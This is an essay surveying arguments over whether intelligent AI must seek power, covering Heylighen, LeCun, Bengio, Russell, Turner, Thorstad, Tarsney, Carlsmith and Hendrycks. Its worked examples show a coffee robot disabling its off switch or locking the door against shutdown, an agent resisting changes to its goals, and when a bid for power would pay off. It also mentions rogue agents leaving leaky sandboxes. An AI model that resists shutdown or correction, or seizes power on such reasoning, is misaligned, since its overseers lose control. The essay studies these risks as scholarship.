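In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August, Heylighen (2026) bases a different objection on how minds cope with having too much to think about. Heylighen studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel.

He begins with living things. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself out of food and energy, a process that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named autopoiesis, or self-production. If the process stops, the organism dies, so some things are good or bad for it, which isn't true of a river. Natural selection gave organisms internal tests that stand in for selection, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. For example, an animal that spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter avoids being poisoned. Other selectors look further ahead, as when an animal sees a thorn bush,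 imagines the pain and walks around it.

According to Heylighen, knowledge and values evolved together, so animals do not form a neutral picture of the world before deciding what they care about. Their eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore the rest, and what they learn depends on what they need.

He then argues that any intelligence would need something similar because of the frame problem, a term from AI research that he uses to mean the impossibility of examining everything that might matter. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess could go in 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could evaluate all of these, so an intelligent system must be able to ignore most options without considering them. Heylighen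 thinks that values make this possible, and that an intelligence separated from values could not tell what was relevant.

The chess example supports only part of this conclusion. Computers beat the best human players without examining every sequence, and without hunger or fear. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules. By playing against itself, it learned which positions tended to lead to a win, and it used those estimates to choose which moves to examine. Its standard of relevance came entirely from one goal its programmers had chosen. If they had rewarded it for losing, it would have learned to examine different moves.

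So an intelligent system needs some way to rank its options, but a final goal and enough experience may supply one. Heylighen could reasonably reply that chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while the world has neither. AI developers produced broadly capable language models by training them on an enormous amount of human writing, not by giving a blank system one goal and leaving it to learn on its own. Heylighen argues that the models absorbed human values from that writing along with human knowledge. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will probably produce a condemnation, because that is what people write. Asked for a way to make more paperclips, it will not suggest using human flesh. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

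This argument counts at most against the strong form. It shows that one method of building intelligence tends to bring certain values with it, but other combinations of intelligence and values remain possible. Even for language models, the link may be looser than Heylighen suggests. He thinks it highly unlikely that their training texts include plans for murder or for overthrowing an elected government, but people have written many crime novels and histories of coups. A model that can write a convincing detective and a convincing murderer has knowledge that either could use.

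### How a critic of orthogonality can agree with Pinker

Heylighen rejects the separation of intelligence from values, but he agrees with Pinker that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In his account, that desire comes from competition. Organisms that had to share scarce resources evolved a drive to take them before others did, and in social animals this led to pecking orders. Language models have a different history, in which developers and users keep the versions that please them. This favours systems that are submissive and sometimes flattering. The models do not rebuild themselves, and if the electricity fails they stop without trying to restore it. Their goals come from users' prompts.

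Pinker thinks that intelligence contains no values and Heylighen thinks that it is full of them, but both trace a mind's particular values to the process that produced it. The claim that intelligence needs values would threaten Pinker's conclusion only if every intelligence needed dominance as one of those values. The frame problem gives no reason to think so. A cook can know, as she must, that the smell of burning matters and the colour of the ceiling doesn't without caring who is in charge of the kitchen.

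If language models absorb values from human writing, they should also absorb ambition, which people write about constantly. This is in tension with Heylighen's reassurance. He distinguishes a model's "acquired preferences" from an organism's inherent values, but an acquired preference can still affect what a system does. He also warns that if AI agents can copy themselves, selection could favor those that copy themselves most, and they might then evolve to compete with people for electricity. He rejects instrumental convergence for separate reasons, which concern whether an agent could ever work out how to gain power over everything and do not depend on where its values come from.

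### Bodies that can come to harm

Enactivists go further than Heylighen in tying thought to life. Their school of cognitive science grew largely out of *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book by Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. They describe thinking as something an organism does in dealing with its surroundings, and many of them hold that it requires a precarious body, one that will fall apart unless it keeps maintaining itself. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, the sugar is food only because the bacterium needs it. A chess program has nothing at stake, so on this view the positions it examines have meaning only for its users.

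Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, so he can accept that nothing matters to a computer and still call it intelligent. A computer that designs a working drug has found a means, whether or not it cares about the patient. An enactivist can answer that both the goal and the intelligence belong to the chemist, and that the computer is a sophisticated tool. Performance tests could not settle this disagreement, because both sides agree about what the computer can do.

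If the enactivists are right, a thinking being would need a drive to keep itself going, and Zador and LeCun would be wrong to say that intelligence can exist without a drive to survive. It would also need at least enough resources to live on, but it would need to gather more only if its supply was unreliable, as in the models of food hoarding. It would not need to outrank others, since even a bacterium can maintain itself without a place in a hierarchy.

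Antonio Damasio had argued, from patients such as EVR, that people need feelings to make good decisions. In 2019 he and Kingson Man proposed making robots from soft materials full of sensors. Such a robot could register damage and strain throughout its body and act to keep itself within safe limits, roughly as an animal regulates its temperature. It would then have its own reason to prefer some outcomes to others, which they hoped would help it behave intelligently in unfamiliar situations.

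This was a proposal, not an experiment, so it does not show that such a robot would think better than one without a vulnerable body. The robot would also lack a safeguard that Zador and LeCun rely on, because it would value its survival for its own sake. Two of these robots with only one charger would be in much the same position as the animals in the Hawk-Dove game, and might learn to fight or to give way. Man and Damasio suggested linking a robot's feelings to those of others, so that harming someone would feel bad to the robot. A designer can therefore make a machine value its survival without giving it a wish to dominate, but the machine's circumstances might teach it to compete.

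### Curiosity and control

A mind might also need drives in order to learn. An agent that wants only food will learn little in a place where it never finds any. Curiosity helps because it makes exploring rewarding before the agent finds anything useful.

In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues built a simple form of curiosity into a program that played the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, rewarding it only when it failed to predict what would happen next. It still learned to get through more than 30% of the first level, since dying early meant seeing the same scenes again. When the researchers later put a television showing random images in a virtual maze and let the program change channels, it made much slower progress because it could always find something unpredictable to watch.

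Curiosity has little to do with rank, and the reward for it fades as the agent learns. Empowerment, another proposed drive, is closer to power. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and its later sensor readings, measured in bits. Where chance plays no part, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about.

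Suppose a robot on a tiled floor can stay where it is or move one tile in any of four directions.

| Where the robot is | Tiles it could be on next | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Locked in a box | 1 | 0 bits |
| End of a narrow corridor | 2 | 1 bit |
| Corner of a room | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Middle of a room | 5 | 2.3 bits |

A robot that seeks empowerment will head for the middle of the room and avoid getting locked in, even if nobody has given it a task. This can prepare it for later tasks. In simulations by Tobias Jung, Polani and Peter Stone, a controller that sought only empowerment swung a pendulum upright and balanced it.

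Whether seeking empowerment is a mild form of wanting power over others depends on which other agents are present. If a second robot obeys the first one's commands, the first can choose among five moves for itself and five for the second. As long as the two don't get in each other's way, that makes 25 possible results and raises the first robot's empowerment to 4.6 bits. A second robot that ignores the first adds nothing, and one that blocks its path reduces its options. The measure counts an obedient person the same way as a lamp with a switch, as something that adds to the results an agent can produce. An agent that wanted only empowerment would therefore have a reason to control people whenever it could.

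But the measure does not depend on how the agent gets its way. A friend who helps willingly adds as much to the agent's empowerment as a servant who obeys out of fear, so empowerment is not the same as dominance, which requires force or threat. People's actual wish for control may also be more limited. Babies a few months old kick more when a ribbon ties their foot to a mobile, apparently because they enjoy making it move, which is hardly a wish for power over anyone. Designers can limit the motive too. Christoph Salge and Polani proposed in 2017 that robots should protect the empowerment of the people around them as well as their own.

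The example of language models suggests that a learner can do without curiosity or a drive for control if someone else chooses what it learns from. Language models acquire much of their knowledge by predicting text written by people who had already done the exploring. An agent that has to discover things for itself has more need of curiosity, and perhaps of some interest in control.

### LeCun's plan for machines with built-in drives

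LeCun wants machines to have drives, but in a separate part of the system. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes such a design, which LeCun (2023) calls "objective-driven" AI in a set of slides. One module estimates the present state of the world, and another predicts the results of a proposed series of actions. A cost module then scores those results, and the system chooses the actions with the lowest cost. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun described the aim as systems that can plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective".

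Part of the cost module is hard-wired, and training cannot change it. LeCun compares this part to the basic drives of animals. He suggests it could reward a robot for having enough energy, meeting new situations, being around people, seeing them happy, and influencing the state of the world, the last of which is close to empowerment. So LeCun thinks an autonomous machine should have several drives of its own, and denies only that dominance has to be one of them.

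He prefers this design to language models partly because he thinks that nobody can control them. LeCun (2024) argues in his slides that if each token (a word or word fragment) has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 500 tokens would be correct only about 0.7% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one, but a model that checks its work can correct some of its mistakes.

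The other part of LeCun's cost module, the critic, learns from experience to predict future costs. This complicates his claim in February 2026 that machines would desire domination only if people hard-wired it into them. Suppose a robot has a hard-wired aversion to running out of energy. Its critic may learn that the battery often runs low after someone else takes the charger. It will then give a bad score to any situation in which someone else controls the charger, although no engineer programmed it to do so. The robot would have a learned reason to seek control of the charger, though this is still far from a love of power.

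### Bengio's plan for prediction without goals

Bengio thinks the danger comes from goals that nobody wrote into AI systems. He agrees with LeCun and Pinker that intelligence does not determine the goals it serves, and told CBS News that it "can be in the service of goals that are not ethical" (*We're racing towards huge dangers*). But in a World Economic Forum podcast he said that today's AI systems have "goals that we did not put in". In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he gave two sources for these goals. Models learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for results, such as the approval of human raters, without specifying how to achieve those results.

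His alternative is Scientist AI, which according to Fortune (2026) would have no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as forming theories about the world and using them to answer questions. It could only compute how probable an answer is.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* how training might produce such a system. To keep it from adopting the goals of the people it learns from, they would label most text as something somebody said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that calls its product safe. The system would learn that the company made this statement and treat whether the product is safe as a separate question.

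They would also never reward the system for what happens after it gives an answer. Suppose people ask it whether a bank will fail. A high estimate of the risk could start a panic that makes the bank fail. A system rewarded for forecasts that later proved correct might learn to cause such panics. Training only on a fixed set of past data would not teach it to do this, and so would give it no reason to influence whether the bank survives.

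This design also offers an answer to the frame problem. A part called the Explainer proposes statements that might help with a particular question, much as a mathematician sketches a proof before checking it. The statements only have to be relevant to the question, and that relevance does not depend on hunger or fear. If the system worked as intended, it would be very good at finding ways to achieve other people's goals, yet have no drives at all. It would then be a counterexample to the claim that intelligence needs drives of its own, though not for enactivists and others who would regard it as a tool.

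But Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that anyone can build it. They say what the labelling of text must achieve but do not give a complete method for it. Their proof that dangerous versions are unlikely depends on assumptions about training and about how rare such versions are among all possible ones. The proof also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

### Where LeCun and Bengio disagree

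LeCun's design and the one by Bengio and colleagues have more in common than their public statements suggest. Both include a predictor that has no goals. LeCun connects his, which predicts the results of actions, to a cost module and lets the whole system act. Bengio and colleagues would allow action only through separate code that people can inspect, and would use their predictor to block proposals that seem too likely to do harm.

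LeCun and Bengio disagree about whether the goals that engineers write will remain the only ones AI systems have. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blamed recent cases of rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. Bengio explains these cases by what the agents were trying to achieve. Both could be right, since a leaky sandbox explains how an agent could get out but not why it would try to. Better sandboxes would help in either case, but if Bengio is right, an agent can acquire a reason to leave that no engineer gave it.

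## Mathematical arguments that power is useful for almost any goal

Bengio worries about goals that no engineer wrote. An AI system could adopt such a goal after reasoning that it would help achieve another, much as the baker wants spare flour because it helps her bake. This is the instrumental reading of "necessary". Several researchers have tried to prove that nearly any final goal, even a harmless one, would give an agent a reason to seek power.

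### From basic drives to power

Omohundro (2008) argued that a system that pursues goals and can improve itself would come to express its goals as a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, and would then protect that function from change. A robot whose goal is to deliver coffee will deliver less of it if it lets someone change that goal to delivering tea. Omohundro also expected these systems to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals.

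Bostrom generalised the claim in 2012 to many final goals and many situations. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that neither his version nor the earlier one made much explicit use of the idea of power. Later writers classed survival, resources and information as forms of power, because each increases what an agent can achieve. Power in this sense is much broader than dominance, since a carpenter can gain it by buying a better saw, without threatening anyone.

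### Russell's coffee robot

In September 2019 LeCun posted his article with Zador on Facebook, and Stuart Russell objected in the comments, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Russell described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on its way, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. Russell said the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person would interfere.

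In a milder version, the robot can disable its own off switch. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, there is a 5% chance that someone will switch the robot off first, and the time and effort of disabling the switch reduces that value by 0.01.

- If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.
- If it disables the switch, it can expect 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

So the machine disables its off switch, although it has no fear of death and takes no pleasure in control. It would do so whenever the chance of a shutdown, multiplied by the value of the task, exceeded what it would lose by disabling the switch. In Russell's version, it loses nothing by pressing the button that does this, so any chance of a shutdown is enough.

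Now suppose the designers add a penalty of 0.1 for disabling the switch. Disabling it brings only 0.89, and the robot leaves it alone.

Russell is right about the problem as he stated it. When Zador asked who said that switching off the human was the optimal solution, Russell answered that it was optimal in the problem he had defined. LeCun mainly replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. The two sides therefore disagree much less about the mathematics than about whether designers will find and include the right penalties.

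That is still a problem for LeCun's claim about hard-wiring, because the coffee robot acts against the people around it without any desire to dominate. Its designers could produce this behaviour just by leaving something out.

### How good the safeguards would have to be

A penalty of 0.1 is enough to deter the robot from disabling its off switch when it has only one cup of coffee to deliver. But suppose it must deliver a cup every morning for 100 days, and each morning there is a 5% chance that someone switches it off for good before it delivers. If it leaves the switch alone, it will deliver about 19 cups on average. If it disables the switch on the first day, it will deliver all 100. The penalty would have to be more than 81 to deter it.

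LeCun pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has brought the coffee. That is true when the task is to fetch a single cup, but many useful tasks have no natural end. Elliot Olds, another participant, gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

The designers also have to specify what the penalty covers. If it covers only disabling the switch, the robot might lock the door so that nobody can reach the switch. If locking the door lowers its reward by 0.02, the robot can expect 0.98 from a single delivery, which is again more than it would expect if it left things as they are. Zador suggested something similar when he said that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he wanted to prevent that too.

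LeCun expected people to correct such gaps as they appeared, much as governments amend laws. He thought this would be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can change a machine's objectives directly. But by Omohundro's reasoning, a robot whose only objective is to get coffee has a reason to resist changes to that objective. Engineers can still correct the robot while they have physical control of it. LeCun's method therefore works best on weak machines, and it has to succeed before a machine can prevent it.

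Zador's argument about retaliation has a similar limit. He said that a robot that attacked people would run a considerable risk, since people might fight back or build robots to protect themselves. Suppose people stop the robot 10% of the time when it disables the switch. Its expected value from disabling the switch is then only 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, so it leaves the switch alone even without any penalty in its goals. If it were clever enough to cut that risk to 2%, the expected value would rise to 0.97 and it would disable the switch.

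LeCun also proposed a second machine, designed only to neutralise a dangerous one. He claimed that it would always win if both had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that it would. Bengio, trying to summarise both sides, took Russell's worry to be that such machines would carry weapons and might have faulty goals of their own. LeCun compared them to police with authority over AI systems only.

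The best real example in the debate was Facebook, where LeCun worked. He said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. LeCun saw this as ordinary correction of a bad objective, while Russell thought it proved his point, since capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. Both descriptions fit, because the company corrected its mistake, but only after the system was in use, and the system could not resist. Bengio added that as agents become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react.

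Russell's remedy was to make machines uncertain about what people want instead of giving them fixed objectives. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the coffee is worth 1 and a 10% chance that it would do harm worth −2, perhaps because the drinker has a heart condition. The person at the switch knows which is true and will turn the robot off only to prevent harm. The robot's expected value is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.69 if it disables the switch. The robot therefore has its own reason to let people stop it, at least as long as it believes they know better.

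### Whether instrumental goals are weak

LeCun argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hard-wired ones. Otherwise, he said, nobody could explain why non-social animals such as orangutans do not try to dominate. Russell did not address this argument.

Orangutans are a poor test because they rarely meet anyone to dominate, so an argument based on usefulness would also predict that they seldom try. LeCun may be right that animals pursue instrumental goals such as power less reliably than they pursue food or safety, but an agent that plans well need not be less reliable in this way. People can be determined about purely instrumental goals, too. For example, someone may spend ten years paying off a mortgage without enjoying the payments.

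### Slow progress and the time to prepare

Pinker was also confident because, in 2015, he expected AI to progress slowly enough for engineers to build in safeguards. LeCun made a similar point in the 2019 debate. He observed that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that, without a plausible design for one, the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels".

Both remarks are now out of date. Tarsney describes language agents, which take an objective in ordinary language, plan how to achieve it and carry out the plan, adjusting as they go. Even Heylighen, who thinks that fears of an AI takeover are exaggerated, calls the recent progress spectacular. People can no longer count on AI progressing slowly enough for safeguards to be ready in time. Fast progress does not prove that safeguards will fail, however, and engineers have had some success in training models to refuse harmful requests.

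### Carlsmith's reply to the argument from evolution

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Pinker, Zador and LeCun that their argument from evolution does not address the instrumental argument. The instrumental argument is based on the usefulness of power, which does not depend on an agent's history, and not on an inference from what people do to what AI systems will do.

Carlsmith took a different version of the objection more seriously. Evolution never tried to prevent animals from seeking power and often rewarded them for it, whereas engineers can train AI systems not to, and this may turn out to be fairly easy. Carlsmith was unsure, partly because some training methods, in which many agents compete, resemble evolution.

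Pinker also joked in *Enlightenment Now* that women are a highly advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer. The field studies show that women do compete for rank, but most people of either sex don't try to rule others. Carlsmith explains this by arguing that seeking great power is usually a bad bet. Few people try to build a billion-dollar company, because the effort is huge and success is unlikely, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People also have moral objections to many ways of gaining power, and they live among others about as capable as they are.

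Carlsmith did not think that a capable agent must seek power. He imagined an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a fault in its goals, supplies only one of two towns during storms. It plans cleverly for this, but might never consider resisting its operators or taking over more computers. Such a system is possible, so intelligence does not strictly require even an instrumental interest in power. Carlsmith doubted that the system would be easy to build, because it would have to overlook useful plans that it could understand.

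### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Russell's robot has one particular goal, but showing that power is useful for almost any goal requires a way to count goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues found one in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their results and criticises how people use them.

In their model an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A goal is simply an assignment of rewards to states. The agent plans perfectly, and a reward one step later is worth a fraction γ of the same reward now. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

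Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here V\* is the total reward from the best plan that starts in *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot in a hallway can go to the kitchen or the office and stay there, or shut down for good. One of these three states brings a reward of 3 at every step, another brings 2, and the last brings 1. There are six ways to assign the rewards.

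| Shut down | Kitchen | Office | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Kitchen |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Office |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Kitchen |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Office |

The robot does best to avoid shutting down for four of these six goals. With nine rooms instead of two, that share would rise to 90%. The measure of power gives a similar result. A robot that has shut down gets 3, 2 or 1 equally often across the goals, so that state has a power of 2. A robot in the hallway that has ruled out shutting down can choose the better of two rooms, so its state has a power of about 2.67.

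Turner and colleagues proved two general results of this kind. First, if the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, once some states have swapped labels, then the first state has at least as much power for most goals. Second, if the agent can also reach each of these two sets of futures in only one way, moving towards the larger set tends to be the best choice. "Most" here means that, for any beliefs about the agent's rewards, if the rewards are swapped among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting cases favour the larger set as the smaller one.

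These results concern keeping options open, and they apply to shutdown because, in the model, shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### From what is useful to what an agent will do

Thorstad thinks people often treat three claims as one. The weakest is that certain things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. The strongest is that they will pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

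The theorems come closest to supporting the weakest claim. Turner and colleagues define power so that an agent has more of it when it is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Thorstad notes that an agent could seek this kind of power to save whales. The mathematics does not imply that the agent would have to take power from people.

He also shows how much the counting depends on how someone describes the options. Suppose the designers replace the robot's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of ten harmless, idle states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can never leave. Ten of the twelve states where the robot could end up are now in Dreamland. If every assignment of rewards is equally likely, the best state will be in Dreamland 83% of the time, so by the same reasoning the robot should usually choose to go there.

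If that is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. But any sensible agent might see that counting sheep is much like being shut down, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will prefer. This is a serious objection to reading the theorems as forecasts. It does not apply to Russell's coffee robot, because his calculation uses one known goal and does not count goals.

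Thorstad also objects that real agents do not get their goals by shuffling rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that does not mean he had a 50% chance of becoming one. Listing further crimes would not make him more likely to harm her either, although each one adds to the number of reward assignments that favour a crime. His upbringing made some values far more likely than others, and training does the same for an AI system.

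In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises a related objection to "designer neutrality". Turner and colleagues assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, but anyone worried about AI wants to know what will happen given the choices those people actually make. Thorstad draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who asked which instrumental goals would follow if little is known about an agent's desires. Gallow found only a few: keeping options open, keeping its present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Even the goal of keeping options open gives an agent no clear reason to disempower people, since a world with fewer people to deal with may offer fewer options.

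These criticisms show that the mathematics cannot replace knowledge of how AI systems get their goals, but not that those goals will be safe. Thorstad argues that language models already understand morality well enough to reject monstrous shortcuts, and reports that GPT-4o refused his suggestion of giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But Carlsmith distinguishes understanding what people want from wanting it too. A skilled fraudster, for example, understands honesty well without valuing it. A model's answer about an imaginary case is therefore weaker evidence of its goals than its behaviour when breaking a rule would help it succeed.

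### Too many obstacles to remove

Heylighen objects that the frame problem would defeat any plan to gain power over everything. An AI that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider an endless list of them, including people, hurricanes, rust, termites, blackouts and software bugs. It would also have to choose a remedy for each and check how the remedies interact. Replacing wood with metal, for example, keeps out termites but lets in rust. With only 20 obstacles and five possible remedies for each, there are about 95 trillion combinations. Heylighen adds that an agent fixed on one goal would lose the flexibility that makes it intelligent.

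This is a good argument against an agent finding the perfect plan for controlling everything, but an agent can seek power without one. The coffee robot only has to notice one switch. People buy locks to protect their belongings without first listing every way they might lose them, and rulers have conquered large countries without knowing everything that could go wrong.

Heylighen is more persuasive in arguing that capable agents are likely to have many values that hold one another in check, which resembles Thorstad's point about the bank. How much protection having many values offers depends on what they are. If an agent cares only about coffee, tea and clean cups, switching it off threatens all three, so none of these values gives it a reason to accept being switched off.

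### Where the claim holds

Tarsney tries to defend what is right in the idea while assuming less than Turner and colleagues did. He drops their assumption that an agent adds up rewards over time, and considers any agent that maximises its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, he supposes they come from a random process that favours no outcome over another and rules out no pattern of preferences except indifference between all outcomes.

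In his framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or vary their probabilities over a wider range. Suppose one café offers tea or coffee, and another offers tea, coffee or juice. No customer does worse at the second, and those who like juice best do better. If each drink is equally likely to be a customer's favourite, and those who like tea or coffee best choose a café at random, two-thirds of customers will go to the second. Now suppose both cafés offer all three drinks, but one gets orders right 80% of the time and the other 60%, with mistakes split evenly between the other two drinks. Everyone who prefers some drinks to others will choose the more reliable café.

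Tarsney proves general versions of both results. He also considers looser comparisons, in which one position would offer more than another if some outcomes were swapped.

| Position B compared with position A | What an agent with unknown goals will do |
|---|---|
| B offers everything A does, and more | Choose B more often than A |
| B is better than A for every goal | Almost certainly choose B |
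| B would offer everything A does, and more, if some outcomes traded places | Choose B at least as often as A |
| B would be better than A for every goal, if some outcomes traded places | Choose B more often than A |

These results give some support to Omohundro. An agent that survives can usually do nothing, which leaves things as they would have been without it, or act to bring about other outcomes. Free information never reduces an agent's choices, because the agent can ignore it. The results also imply that an agent may accept some loss or risk to gain power, if the gain is large enough.

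But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other nine. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0 does better in the first position, where its expected value is 1 rather than 0.92. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 does better in the second, where its expected value is 0.25 rather than 0.11. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

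The exception is an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning it could bring about any outcome it likes with certainty. No position could be better for any goal, and power close to this would be nearly as attractive. Suppose an agent expects 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 if it cooperates with people, but could instead make a bid for power that brings 0.95 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The bid is worth making if its chance of success is above about 32%. An agent that already expects 0.8 would need a chance above about 84%. With many rivals of similar strength, the chance might be 1%, which is too low for either agent.

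Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be more predictive for an AI system far more capable than everyone else than for one among equals. Among equals, a bid for power is risky and may mean losing other things the agent values, such as a quiet life. He does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and training might give them a strong aversion to seeking power.

Gaining power also does not always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without dominating the others. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and will not give way, as in the Hawk-Dove game. An agent that wants something people will not give it could then have a reason to use force, even if it has no wish to rank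 above them.

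## Evidence from AI systems

Tarsney's theorems describe agents with randomly generated goals, whereas real AI systems get their goals from training. Researchers can put these systems in situations where power or survival is at stake and record what they do. Because the systems have no ancestors that fought over food or mates, studying them is the nearest thing to a test of Pinker's claim that a clever system with a different history need not want what primates want.

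### Intelligence without competing ancestors

In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. By 2026, AI systems could also help with research mathematics and work on software for hours with little supervision. They still make mistakes that a careful person would not, but they find ways to achieve goals in a wide range of situations, which is what intelligence means in this debate.

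A system can become intelligent without natural selection having acted on its ancestors. This partly answers whether intelligence needs evolved drives in order to develop, but it may still depend on them indirectly. Language models learned from people, so if rivalry helped make humans clever, the models may have acquired some of the results. AlphaZero did not learn from people, but it learned by playing against itself, which is a kind of contest.

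The constitutive reading is harder to settle this way. Refuting it requires an AI system that is intelligent but lacks a drive for dominance, and a system that did not inherit the drive might have acquired it in training. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks language models have no drives at all. In *What Does AI Want?*, he points out that a model does nothing when nobody is using it, and he contrasts the drives of evolved creatures, which persist from one situation to the next, with the narrow targets people give to software. An idle model looks rather like Laplane's patients, who acted only when prompted. But a model working as an agent may go on for hours after a single instruction, making choices that nobody specified, so its idleness between tasks is weak evidence about what it would do to keep a task going.

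### Hendrycks's argument that selection will start again

If selection gave people these drives, it might also give them to machines. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it probably will. He relied on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, which are together enough for natural selection to occur in any material:

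- **Variation.** Many AI systems exist, and they differ.
- **Inheritance.** Developers carry features of existing systems over into new ones.
- **Differential success.** People use and copy some systems more than others.

Hendrycks then argued that competition would decide which features spread. A company that lets AI make more of its decisions may beat one that waits for human approval, so he expected companies to hand over control. He also expected them to choose the most effective agents, which he thought would be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by morality. Animals can evolve to help relatives, or others that return the favour, but Hendrycks doubted that either kinship or reciprocity would hold between people and far more capable AI systems.

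The process could also be quick. If 1% of agents have a trait that gets them copied 10% more often than the rest in each generation, agents with that trait will be a majority after about 49 generations. That would take more than 1,200 years for humans, at 25 years a generation, but less than a year for software that developers replace every week.

Lewontin's conditions show that some traits will spread, but not which ones. As in the Hawk-Dove game, whether ruthless AI agents would spread depends on how much they lose by being ruthless, which people currently decide.

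### The comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich build their reply in *The Selfish Machine?* on this point. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders choose which dogs have puppies. Many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed or refused to breed from dogs that attacked them. Other breeders selected for fighting dogs and got them. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. That is fair if the question is whether selection is happening, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting what selection will produce.

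By Boudry and Friederich's criterion, a population is domesticated when people control its reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided what to build and release, not because GPT-4 made varied copies of itself that competed with each other. Developers also have a reason to discard systems that grab power or deceive users, as Belyaev discarded his more aggressive foxes. Boudry and Friederich add that AI development differs from ordinary evolution in other ways. Companies borrow ideas from rivals' products, and engineers can redesign a whole system at once instead of waiting for small changes to add up.

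Hendrycks's worry about markets remains, because firms in a race may get a result that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer despite competition. Passengers avoid airlines that crash. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security lapses at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

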